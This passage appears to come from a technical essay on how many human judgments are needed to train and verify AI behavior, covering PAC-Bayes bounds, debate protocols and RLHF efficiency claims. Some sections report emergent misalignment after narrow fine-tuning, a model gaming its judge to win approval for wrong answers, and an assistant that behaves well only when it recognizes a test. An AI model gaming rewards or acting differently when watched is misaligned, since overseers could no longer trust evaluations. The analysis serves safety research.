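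For k = 100, a tolerance of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 7,200 labels. Each additional bit adds about 69 labels. Changing only the prior could raise the bound for the same model to about 7.8 trillion labels, because k would be 112 billion if every setting of its 7 billion 16-bit weights were equally likely.

People's answers contain errors, so no candidate may fit them all. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, gives a bound for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, a candidate's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on the labeled ones by at most:

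√((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Reducing this margin to 0.01 takes about 362,000 labels when k is 100, or 50 times as many as before. The guarantee holds even if the prior is badly wrong, but such a prior weakens it by giving the intended behavior a tiny weight.

Far fewer answers could be enough if the questions are well chosen. If each question splits the remaining weight in half, 100 consistent answers exactly identify a candidate with weight 2^(−100). Dagan and colleagues prove that two simple kinds of question are enough to find the target with an average number of questions within one of the entropy: whether the target comes before a given place in a fixed order, and whether it is a given candidate. Comparisons between existing drafts rarely split the weight so evenly, so 100 is a best case.

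A learner that relies on its prior can also stop early, once the remaining candidates mostly agree. Dasgupta points out that this is justified only if the prior accurately reflects how likely each target is.

### How small a change is enough

Researchers measure how small a change to a language model produces an intended behavior, because they can't look up the weight that pretraining gives to that behavior. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained the language model RoBERTa to recognize paraphrases by adjusting only 200 numbers, which a fixed random rule spread across all the model's weights. RoBERTa reached 90% of the performance it had when training could adjust every weight. The smallest number of adjustable values that reaches this 90% level is the task's *intrinsic dimension*, which tended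 to be lower for larger models.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number much further. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and changed only 13 parameters (208 bits). Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, though the gain may be smaller, because the paper elsewhere gives the untrained model's accuracy as 88.2%. In a second experiment with harder training problems, training 13 parameters raised the average score on six math tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

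Training that changes few numbers can still use many judgments. In the GSM8K experiment, the model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes, so a program scored about 90,000 answers. A small update does give a better guarantee of performance on new problems. By McAllester's formula, a model with a 208-bit update should score at most about ten percentage points lower on new problems of the same kind than on the 7,500 training problems.

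Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and mainly needed to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable numbers to perform as well as Qwen. With the same 13 numbers, training on worked solutions reached only 83%. The researchers think this is because a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, all of it about the task, whereas a worked solution contains many irrelevant details that a small update has no room to store.

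Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a prior-weight bound to guarantee the accuracy of a model with 4 billion weights. Their prior gives more weight to updates with shorter descriptions. The bound depends on the size of the final update, not on how they found it, so they first trained a large update, then trained a much smaller one to imitate the result and rounded the smaller update's numbers to five levels.

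They did this for math, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's accuracy, and 6 to 11 points below what the compressed model achieved. In three of the four subjects, the size of the update accounted for seven or eight points of that shortfall, which by their formula implies an update of several thousand bits. Even so, the guarantees relied on between 439,000 and 2.5 million prompts with answers that a program could check, and the guarantees apply only if the model's future questions resemble its training questions.

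The value of a judgment also depends on the model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimated how individual comparisons affected a model's performance on validation data, and found that a comparison that helps one model can harm another. The number of judgments needed for one model may therefore be a poor estimate of the number needed for another.

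### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* made prominent, is that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, the later training should need little data. *LIMA* acknowledges that good examples take a lot of mental effort to write and that an adversarial prompt can often get a weak reply from the finished model. Its 1,000 examples are complete replies, each of which contains far more information than a choice between two replies.

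*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that the hypothesis holds for style but not for accuracy. On tasks such as math, improvements in style and formatting leveled off after about 100 examples, while performance kept rising as a power of the number of examples. Evaluations based on human preference can miss this, because people may prefer a reply in the right style even when its reasoning is no better. Comparisons seem to be especially informative about style. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found that most of the internal features associated with preferred replies in several language models were related to style and text organization.

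In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that the disagreement comes from vague definitions. They measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the pretrained model. The program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the model's weights.

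A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph of plain text, raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without help, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. For translation into French, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score on a standard measure from 22.6 to 34.4.

Reaching the best possible score took much longer programs. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits on GSM8K, and the smaller SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion, roughly as many as its weights contain. After the developers' later training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, though this training had included data for the same tests. The hypothesis therefore seems to hold for reaching a good score but not the best one.

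All these lengths are upper bounds, because someone may find a shorter program. They also leave out the data and computation used to find the program. If a learner had to find a 4,358-bit description from random labels, the prior-weight bound would be about 300,000 labels at a tolerance of 1%, or 30,000 at 10%. Someone who already knew the description could supply it all at once.

### Instructions in words

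A written instruction can convey much more information than a comparison. If the tenant was equally likely to write any of a million instructions, the one they write conveys about 20 bits, which would take at least 20 comparisons.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, compare four kinds of feedback on a solution with several steps. Suppose the boiler message has five parts, such as the greeting and the request, with ten possible versions of each, and only one combination is what the tenant wants. Their measure of difficulty then gives these figures, apart from constant factors:

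| What the tenant tells the assistant | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole message is right | 100,000 |
| Which part is the first wrong one | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong part | 5 |
| The whole correct message | 1 |

If the tenant only says whether the whole message is right, the assistant may have to try almost every combination, but if the tenant points to the first wrong part, the assistant can work through the versions of one part at a time. These results assume that the assistant can tell which candidates are consistent with the feedback. It might not be able to if the tenant says "Make it firmer", because the tenant could mean adding a deadline or a legal threat.

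A language model can also turn judgments into written instructions. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) had a language model read 20 comparisons and propose principles to explain them. Their program merged similar principles, tested them on other comparisons and turned the best into a prompt. They compared a model using this prompt with one fine-tuned by direct preference optimization on about 1,000 comparisons. Across seven datasets, another language model acting as judge chose the prompted model's replies about 70% of the time.

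Other results in the paper suggest that this finding depended largely on what the model already knew, so it doesn't show that 20 judgments can replace 1,000. Using 10 to 50 comparisons gave similar results on average, with no steady improvement as the number grew. On five of the datasets, the prompts won 70% of comparisons when the principles appeared as a descriptive paragraph and 47% when they appeared as a numbered list, so the form of the prompt mattered a great deal. In a separate test on held-out comparisons, a judge predicted the preferred reply 77% of the time without the principles and 81% with them, so most of what it needed was already in the model.

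The results also depended on the judge. With the same settings, on a dataset of general requests for help, one judge preferred the prompted model's replies 58% of the time and another 29%. The main judge agreed with the datasets' own labels on 60% to 70% of the pairs used to check it. Krishnan and colleagues accept that short sets of principles don't work well when preferences cover many different tasks, and recommend fine-tuning when thousands of labels are available.

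### When the prior fills the gap wrongly

If several behaviors fit all the judgments, the prior determines which one the model learns. If the tenant consistently picks short drafts that are also blunt, the model will tend toward "be brief" or "be blunt," whichever was more likely to begin with. The prior-weight bound doesn't rule out learning the wrong one, because it covers only cases like those the tenant judged.

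Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) later fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

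One explanation is that the financial examples fit two behaviors, giving reckless advice about money and giving harmful answers in general. Suppose pretraining makes the general behavior a million times as likely as the narrow one. Any number of financial examples would leave this ratio unchanged. A good answer on an unrelated subject shifts it toward the narrow behavior, because a model with the general behavior gives one only about 59% of the time. If training worked like ideal probability updating, about 27 such answers would be enough to cancel the million-to-one advantage. Real training is less orderly, but the calculation illustrates how a few examples that distinguish the two behaviors can achieve much more than thousands that fit both.

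Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some evidence that the original model influences the outcome of narrow fine-tuning. Misalignment varied across test questions, and the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterward. They also varied the training schedule to look for a model that fit the narrow examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

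These experiments show that a model can fit its training examples well while learning something much broader than the examples demonstrate. They mostly used harmful examples, so they don't show how often ordinary preference data has such effects.

Developers may be able to predict some of these effects before training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) had language models read part of a fine-tuning dataset and forecast the misbehavior that training on it would cause. On 136 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had a Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) of 0.083 after reading 100 examples from each dataset. Always answering 50% would score 0.25 on yes-or-no outcomes, but always answering with the average rate of misbehavior would do better if misbehavior was rare. Reading 200 or 350 examples made the forecasts slightly worse.

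## Testing a finished system with few judgments

Checking that a trained system behaves as intended can take fewer judgments than specifying the behavior, because the system supplies a candidate and people only have to confirm or reject it. A learner needed ten questions to find the tenant's formality cutoff to within 0.001. If the assistant reports that it uses a cutoff of 0.62, people can check this with two judgments, one just below it and one just above.

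The same applies to the tenant's ranking of 1,000 drafts by ten features. A learner that starts from nothing needs at least 153 answers. If the assistant reports its weights, a program can list the comparisons a teacher would use to convey the resulting ranking, about 18 on average. If the tenant agrees with the assistant on all of them, the two rankings are identical. A disagreement shows that the assistant's ranking is wrong but doesn't identify the right one.

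Checking isn't always cheaper. Confirming that a draft is the best of 1,000 unrelated ones takes 999 comparisons, as many as finding it.

### A driving test for robots

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) have the robot answer the questions instead of the tester, who already has a reward function. They aim for a short test, like a driving test, that works for any robot. A robot is exactly aligned if, from every state, its policy earns as much of the tester's reward as the best policy would.

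The method assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks the best actions under some reward function. It also assumes that this function is a weighted sum of the same features as the tester's. The tester works out which inequalities the reward weights must satisfy and removes the redundant ones, as in Brown and Niekum's teaching algorithm. The remaining inequalities define the set of acceptable weights, and the tester then asks the robot questions that show whether its weights belong to this set. Unlike the teaching algorithm, the test can't allow a worse action to tie with the best one, because a robot whose weights are all zero would then pass, even though it has no reason to prefer any action.

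The length of the test depends on what each answer reveals:

| What an answer reveals | Questions for ten features |
|---|---|
| All the robot's reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward for one state | At most 10 |
| The total reward it expects from a state or an action | At most 40, if each action has at most three possible results |
| Which of two courses of action it prefers | One for each remaining inequality, if suitable pairs exist |

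In one example, a robot crosses an island to reach a green square worth 50 points. Each white square subtracts one point and each water square subtracts 50. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational robot. The first checks that it would rather finish than wander over more white squares, and the second that it would rather cross white squares than water. These answers rule out every set of weights that could lead to a wrong action, though they don't reveal the robot's exact weights.

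Brown and colleagues also tried a driving simulation in which the tester couldn't write down a reward function. A simulated person compared pairs of car trajectories, and a program turned the answers into a test by removing duplicates, near-ties and redundant questions. One test kept only six of 100 comparisons and still classified every reward function correctly. The simulated person had to answer all 100 before the program could pick those six, so the saving comes from using the same six questions on many robots.

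With real human preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, the best test was 72% accurate. They had aimed for a roughly equal mix of acceptable and unacceptable reward functions, so guessing would have scored about 50%. They labeled each reward function by watching one trajectory and judging whether it looked reasonable. They acknowledge that this misses mistakes in situations a reasonable driver rarely reaches, so some of the test's apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

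### Two questions for every environment

A theorem in the same paper extends the test to all environments that share the same states and reward function. The tester designs two environments in which the robot can stay in its current state or gamble between the best and worst states.

Suppose a state is worth 0.6 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. In the first environment, the gamble offers a 59% chance of the best state, so the robot should stay. In the second, it offers 61%, so the robot should gamble. A robot that does both must value the state between 0.59 and 0.61. The tester sets up every other state in the same way, and a robot that passes in every state is aligned to within the chosen tolerance. Amin and Singh's learner needed more environments because it had to search for the point of indifference, while the tester already knows where that point should be.

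Two queries are enough because each one reveals the robot's entire policy in an environment built for the test. With 100 states, each query reveals 98 choices, for a total of 196. The tester also has to know the value of every state to within 0.01, and people who resort to giving judgments usually lack that knowledge.

### When testers can see only behavior

A language model doesn't come with a short list of reward weights, and it may not act on one consistently. Brown and colleagues prove that testers who can only watch a system's actions cannot establish exact alignment with any finite number of observations. A system that picks the right action with probability p each time passes n tests with probability pⁿ, which never reaches zero. A system that errs 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests.

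Testers can still put an upper bound on the system's failure rate. Suppose they try it on n cases drawn at random from those it will handle, and people find no failures. If the true failure rate were f, the chance of this would be (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, since a higher rate would produce at least one failure in at least 95% of such tests.

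| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Judging time at four seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 20 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 3.3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 33 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 3,300 hours |

Rates this low can matter, because an assistant that sends ten million messages a day and fails once in a million makes ten serious mistakes a day. A single failure during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the same assurance then requires over 50% more trials.

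These figures also assume that people recognize every failure. If they miss half, a clean result limits the failure rate only to 6/n. If people also wrongly object to one acceptable message in 1,000, three million trials produce about 3,000 false alarms that someone has to review.

A developer who knows where failures can occur needs far fewer trials. Suppose only messages about legal disputes can go badly wrong, and they make up 1% of the assistant's work. Then 30,000 trials on those messages without a failure would indicate that the overall failure rate is below one in a million. This works only if the developer is right that the other 99% of the work is safe.

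### Tests that differ from real use

The 3/n rule applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose messages about legal disputes make up one in 1,000 test cases but one in ten cases in use, and the assistant gets half of them wrong. It then fails on 0.05% of test cases but 5% of cases in use, and it has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 test cases without a failure.

Coverage also describes the gap between the test and actual use. If no kind of case is more than C times as common in use as in the test, the limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3C/n. In this example, C is 100, so 3,000 clean trials show only that the failure rate in use is below 10%. If a kind of case never appears in the test, the test puts no limit on its failure rate.

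A system that recognizes tests causes a similar problem, even when the test cases are realistic. Suppose an assistant misbehaves in 1% of ordinary cases, but recognizes 99% of tests and behaves well in those. It fails only one test in 10,000 and has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 in a row. If it recognizes every test, no number of trials will reveal the problem. The short test for robots has the same weakness, because a robot that gives the expected answers but doesn't act on them will pass. Testers can instead judge a random sample of a system's real work afterward, which gives it no test to recognize, but by then a failure may already have done harm.

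### Using debate to check long tasks

So far, each judgment has covered a whole output. A person can judge a message to a landlord in seconds, but a long contract or a research report might take days. Debate can reduce this work. One AI system defends an answer, another tries to find a flaw in it, and a person judges the dispute.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a version of debate in which one system writes out every step of its work, a second system points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. If people's answers are perfectly consistent, the number of human judgments per debate stays constant however many steps the task has. Each system's work grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. The theorem also requires *cross-examination*, in which the systems answer some questions through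 separate copies that can't coordinate their answers.

When people's answers vary, the first system must also predict how their answers would split. In one example, it reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because it predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the second system objects, people judge that study, and the first system wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

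The number of judgments is then of order K², where K measures how sensitive the final result is to these shares. If no share is off by more than one percentage point, the chance of a given final answer changes by less than K percentage points. Debate saves judgments only if K grows more slowly than √T, where T is the number of steps. In the worst case, K is of the same order as T.

A constant can still be very large. With the published protocol's figures and K = 1, people would have to answer the disputed question about 20 million times. A computer-checked version of the proof has different constants. The protocol also guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, so a reliable verdict takes several debates.

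The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that a person with enough time could check the whole argument step by step. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that these formal analyses treat human judgments as defining what is correct, so debate can't correct a mistake that people generally make. The count of judgments is for one debate, so training a system on a million debates would require at least a million judgments if a person decided each one.

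### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that neither side can locate the error. For example, it might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows the claim is false. But if the debater says each of many ranges contains no factor, its opponent has to name the range that contains one, and there is no publicly known fast way to find it.

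In response, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have the opponent estimate the probability that each part is true. The first debater must then show that one of these estimates is wrong, so an argument with a hidden flaw no longer wins by default. But a correct argument can also lose if it depends on many uncertain parts all being true. The method therefore works only for claims with a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly.

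Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, turn this idea into a count. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and the first debater says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the studies the debater counted as supportive are not, so checking one at random exposes the error at least one time in four, and the sensitivity, ρ, is 4. The opponent picks one of those studies at random, the first debater breaks the claim about it into smaller claims, and they repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

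With d levels, each run takes one human judgment and catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and five levels, that probability is at least one in 1,024, so by the same calculation as before, about 3,070 judgments give a 95% chance of catching the false claim. Checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgments if every claim has 99 parts. If a claim requires all 99 studies to be right, ρ is 99 and the method saves no judgments. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order ρᵈ, but it includes the honest debater's queries as well as the person's, so it isn't a minimum for human judgments alone.

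A second debater may not be necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They show that a single untrusted system can prove its result with on the order of 1/ε human judgments if the result would stay the same even if a share ε of the answers it relies on were wrong. To change such a result, the system has to falsify more than that share, so random checks are likely to find a false answer. If ε is 1%, about 300 checks find one 95% of the time. The proof assumes that the system has limited computing power, and it doesn't cover results that depend on every answer being right.

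Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge needs to read only about 33 bits to check a computation with a billion logic gates, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Some very small figures for debate, including this one, do not count human judgments. The 33 bits are bits of the debaters' messages and the original problem.

The results above are about checking an answer, while *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) is about how many mistakes debaters make while learning what the judge accepts. Some of its problems take d mistakes to learn when every verdict is right, but at least on the order of dk when k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees answers instead of verdicts, k wrong answers add only slightly more than k mistakes in the long run. The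 paper also describes problems that opposing debaters can never learn but cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

### Experiments with debate

Experiments on debate have mostly measured whether it makes judges more accurate, not how many judgments it saves. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 decisions from people about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

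The improvement is encouraging, but guessing would give 50%. The debate group also started ten points below the other group, so some of its gain may be a return toward the average. At 57.6% accuracy, an answer carries at most 0.017 bits of information, so a learner would need about 60 independent answers for each bit. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

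Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on math problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Adding a critic delayed this and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. No people judged these debates, so the experiment doesn't show how many human judgments such training would need. Critiques also had to be limited to at most 150 words, because in early runs without a limit the critic won almost every debate by writing longer ones, which the judge tended to favor.

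## Checking the claim of thousandfold savings in language-model training

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, project that a language model trained on one million judgments could match one trained on a billion. The team, at Google DeepMind, measured a saving of about tenfold and extrapolated the rest. Five questions help in assessing a claim of this kind:

1. What did the researchers count? The total might be prompts, comparisons or only the labels that people supplied, and it might leave out judgments used to tune the method.
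2. What did they compare the method with? A large saving over an outdated method may be a small one over current practice.
3. Who gave the judgments, and who graded the finished model?
4. At what level of performance did they compare the methods?
5. Which numbers did they measure, and which did they project?

The fourth question matters because learning curves flatten out. If an older method levels off at a 70% win rate, a method that reaches 71% saves an unlimited number of judgments, even though its replies are barely better.

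### The experiment

Asghari and colleagues started with a version of Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters, that had learned to imitate good replies but had not yet gone through RLHF. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and math. For each prompt, an algorithm chose two replies and received one judgment of which was better. The researchers then measured the *win rate* on 1,000 new prompts, meaning the average chance that the judge prefers the trained model's reply to the original model's. They compared four algorithms:

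| Algorithm | Replies that the judge compares | When training updates the model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two from the original model | After all the judgments are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Two from the latest model | After every 25,600 judgments, starting again from the original model |
| Online RLHF | Two picked at random from 16 by the latest model | After every 64 judgments |
| Information-directed exploration | The two of those 16 whose outcome is most uncertain | After every 64 judgments |

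The last algorithm measures uncertainty by adding an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. They share the reward model's main network but start from different random weights, so their estimates can differ. Each one estimates the chance that reply A beats reply B, and the algorithm requests a judgment on the pair whose estimates vary most. If all 100 estimates are 50%, the variance is zero, and the algorithm treats the pair as a known tie. If half are 10% and half are 90%, the variance is 0.16, and a judgment would show which half is closer to the truth.

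In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of replies was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

Earlier online methods improved at first and then got much worse. If the reward model gives a reply probability p of winning, the reply's training signal is p − ½, which makes likely winners more probable and likely losers less probable. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. The model trains on each pair in both orders, so without the nudge, a signal of 0.3 for one reply is canceled by −0.3 for the other. With the nudge, training slightly favors the model's own replies overall, which may keep the model stable.

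### What the tenfold saving includes

The exploring algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 judgments to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000, a measured reduction of more than tenfold.

Offline RLHF is a weak baseline, though, because it collects no judgments on the improved model's replies. Asghari and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had already found periodic retraining better. A comparison at 20,000 judgments also can't show the advantage of periodic RLHF, which first retrains after 25,600.

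The saving combines two changes, collecting judgments online and choosing which pair to ask about. Comparing the exploring algorithm with online RLHF nearly isolates the second change. The exploring algorithm's reward model also has a more complex final stage, but the researchers found that this didn't help the other algorithms. In their curves, online RLHF does better than offline RLHF, and the exploring algorithm does better still, so both changes seem to help. They report the saving only for the two changes together, and exploration alone must save less than that at the same level of performance.

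The count also excludes tuning. The team developed all four algorithms by trial and error. With real people, a developer could reuse one set of 200,000 offline judgments for every trial, but an online algorithm uses judgments of the model's latest replies, so each trial would need new ones. Ten trials of 20,000 judgments each would require as many judgments as the offline dataset.

### A judge that follows the learner's formula

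The judge that answered the questions in this experiment was a reward model, not a person. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model than Gemma 9B, and had been trained on real human feedback. It gave each reply a reward, then chose between replies at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. Its answers therefore contained errors, but exactly the kind that the learner's reward model assumes.

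The same judge also graded the finished models. If it overrates long or confident replies, a model can raise its win rate by writing them, whether or not people would like them. An algorithm that learned the judge's biases faster would look more efficient.

Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are more likely to carry over to people because the judge is much more complex than the models it trains. This is reasonable, since the learner probably can't copy the judge exactly. But the judge has a single fixed reward function, so the experiment doesn't include groups with different preferences or people who tend to pick the reply on the left. Exploration could even make disagreement a bigger problem, because people may disagree most about replies that differ in meaning. The tenfold saving is good evidence about learning one stable reward function from answers that fit the assumed formula,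 but much weaker evidence about learning from many real people.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

To project further, Asghari and colleagues fitted a formula to the win rates of the exploring algorithm and offline RLHF:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of judgments, and a and b are fitted separately for each algorithm. The share of comparisons that the model loses, 1 − w, falls as a power of n, and b determines how fast. Suppose offline RLHF needs m judgments to match the exploring algorithm's win rate after n. Setting the two formulas equal gives:

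(m/a_offline)^(b_offline) = (n/a_exploring)^(b_exploring)

So m grows in proportion to n^r, where r is the exploring algorithm's b divided by offline RLHF's b. Between the measured result and the projection, n rises 50-fold, from 20,000 to 1 million, and m rises 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to 1 billion. That requires 50^r = 5,000, so r = ln 5,000 / ln 50, or about 2.18.

The projection therefore implies that one exponent is about 2.2 times the other. Each time the number of chosen judgments doubles, the number of offline judgments needed to match them would rise by a factor of 4.5. The projected saving depends heavily on this ratio:

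| Ratio of exponents | Saving at 20,000 judgments | Saving at 1 million judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 10 | about 70 |
| 2 | 10 | 500 |
| 2.18 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 10 | about 3,500 |

Small errors in the win rate also matter, because the curves are fairly flat. If offline RLHF's exponent is 0.05 and its model loses 23% of comparisons, lowering the loss rate to 22% would take about 2.4 times as many judgments.

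The formula assumes that, with enough judgments, both algorithms win every comparison. A model with 9 billion parameters may stop improving well before that, which would make the projected saving too high. If offline RLHF levels off first, the projection is too low, and eventually no number of offline judgments would be enough to match the other algorithm. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so projecting to a billion judgments means extrapolating by a factor of 5,000.

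*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a different formula, which gives a very different projection. The paper models training as picking the best of many replies whose rewards follow a bell curve. The best of N such replies beats the average by about √(2 ln N) standard deviations, and the number of judgments limits how many replies a learner can tell apart. The gain in reward from M judgments should therefore grow like √(log M).

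Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best reward that training achieved. Growth in proportion to √M fit much worse, but a plain logarithm fit almost as well.

Suppose the gains from both of Asghari and colleagues' algorithms were proportional to √(log M), the simplest version of this law, and differed only in the constant. A tenfold saving at 20,000 judgments would then grow to about 25-fold at a million. Using log M instead gives the same figure. Aouad and colleagues studied only fixed sets of comparisons, so applying their law to an exploring algorithm is a guess. Still, the calculation shows how much of the thousandfold figure comes from the choice of formula.

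### What could change the exponent

With Bradley–Terry errors, better questions often reduce the number of judgments needed only by a constant factor, which stays the same as judgments accumulate. For one chosen question to provide as much information as 1,000 random ones, its feature difference would have to be about 32 times as large (the square root of 1,000), or the answers to the random questions would have to be predictable more than 99.9% of the time.

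*Neural Active Learning with Performance Guarantees* (2021) notes that, in the general theory, the exponent improves only when answers contain very little noise. The simulated judge's answers contain more noise than that.

Some problems with a helpful structure are exceptions. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a result for functions that are flat except for sudden jumps. In d dimensions, the error after n measurements falls as n^(−1/(d−1)) when the learner chooses where to measure and as n^(−1/d) when it doesn't. The ratio of these exponents is 2 in two dimensions but only 1.1 in ten, so this result can't easily explain a ratio of 2.2.

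Another result in the same paper allows larger savings. For smooth, bowl-shaped functions, the error falls as n^(−1/2) when the learner chooses measurements as it goes, compared with n^(−2/(4+d)) when it fixes them in advance. The ratio of the exponents is (4 + d)/4, which is 2.25 in five dimensions and 3.5 in ten. A learner that chooses as it goes can concentrate its measurements near the bottom of the bowl, while one with a fixed plan has to spread them out. But nobody has shown that a language model's possible replies have even roughly this shape.

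Looking for the best option can change the exponent in the tenant's case too. A knockout tournament finds the best of 1,000 drafts with 999 comparisons, but a list of questions fixed in advance needs all 499,500 pairs, since any two drafts might be the top two. The tournament grows in proportion to the number of drafts and the fixed list grows with its square, so the ratio of the exponents is about 2. This argument requires consistent answers, but online RLHF works a little like a tournament, since the winners of earlier comparisons influence which replies the model writes next.

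Poor coverage in the offline data may be the most plausible reason for a growing advantage. If only one in 1,000 of the original model's replies is excellent, offline data would contain very few excellent replies. But if each round of online training makes the model's average reply as good as the best tenth of its earlier ones, excellent replies become typical after three rounds. Finding replies that are ten times rarer then takes ten times as much offline data but only one more round online. This advantage comes from online collection, so plain online RLHF should have it too. If the exponent for plain online RLHF turned out to be close to the exploring algorithm's, exploration would be contributing mainly a constant factor.

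Some theoretical results suggest that neither change has to affect the exponent. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) studies a learner that always acts on its current best estimate, without any special exploration and with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Over T requests, it loses a total reward on the order of log T, so its average loss falls roughly as 1/T. If its data cover the best policy, an offline learner needs on the order of 1/ε samples to reach a loss of ε, which is the same rate.

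### How RLHF improves with more judgments

Asghari and colleagues contrast their results with *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), which they describe as finding little gain from much more preference data. In the experiment behind that finding, Hou and colleagues trained a policy on more than 200,000 prompts using an already trained reward model, without adding any preference data. Performance on tasks such as math and coding rose quickly and then leveled off, even though the reward model's scores kept rising.

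Hou and colleagues trained a reward model on solutions to up to 11,000 math questions. It got better at picking good solutions almost in proportion to the number of questions. Adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions, which suggests that spreading judgments over many prompts is a good use of them.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that increasing the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered performance. This is another result about prompts, so it provides little evidence about how many judgments a reward model needs.

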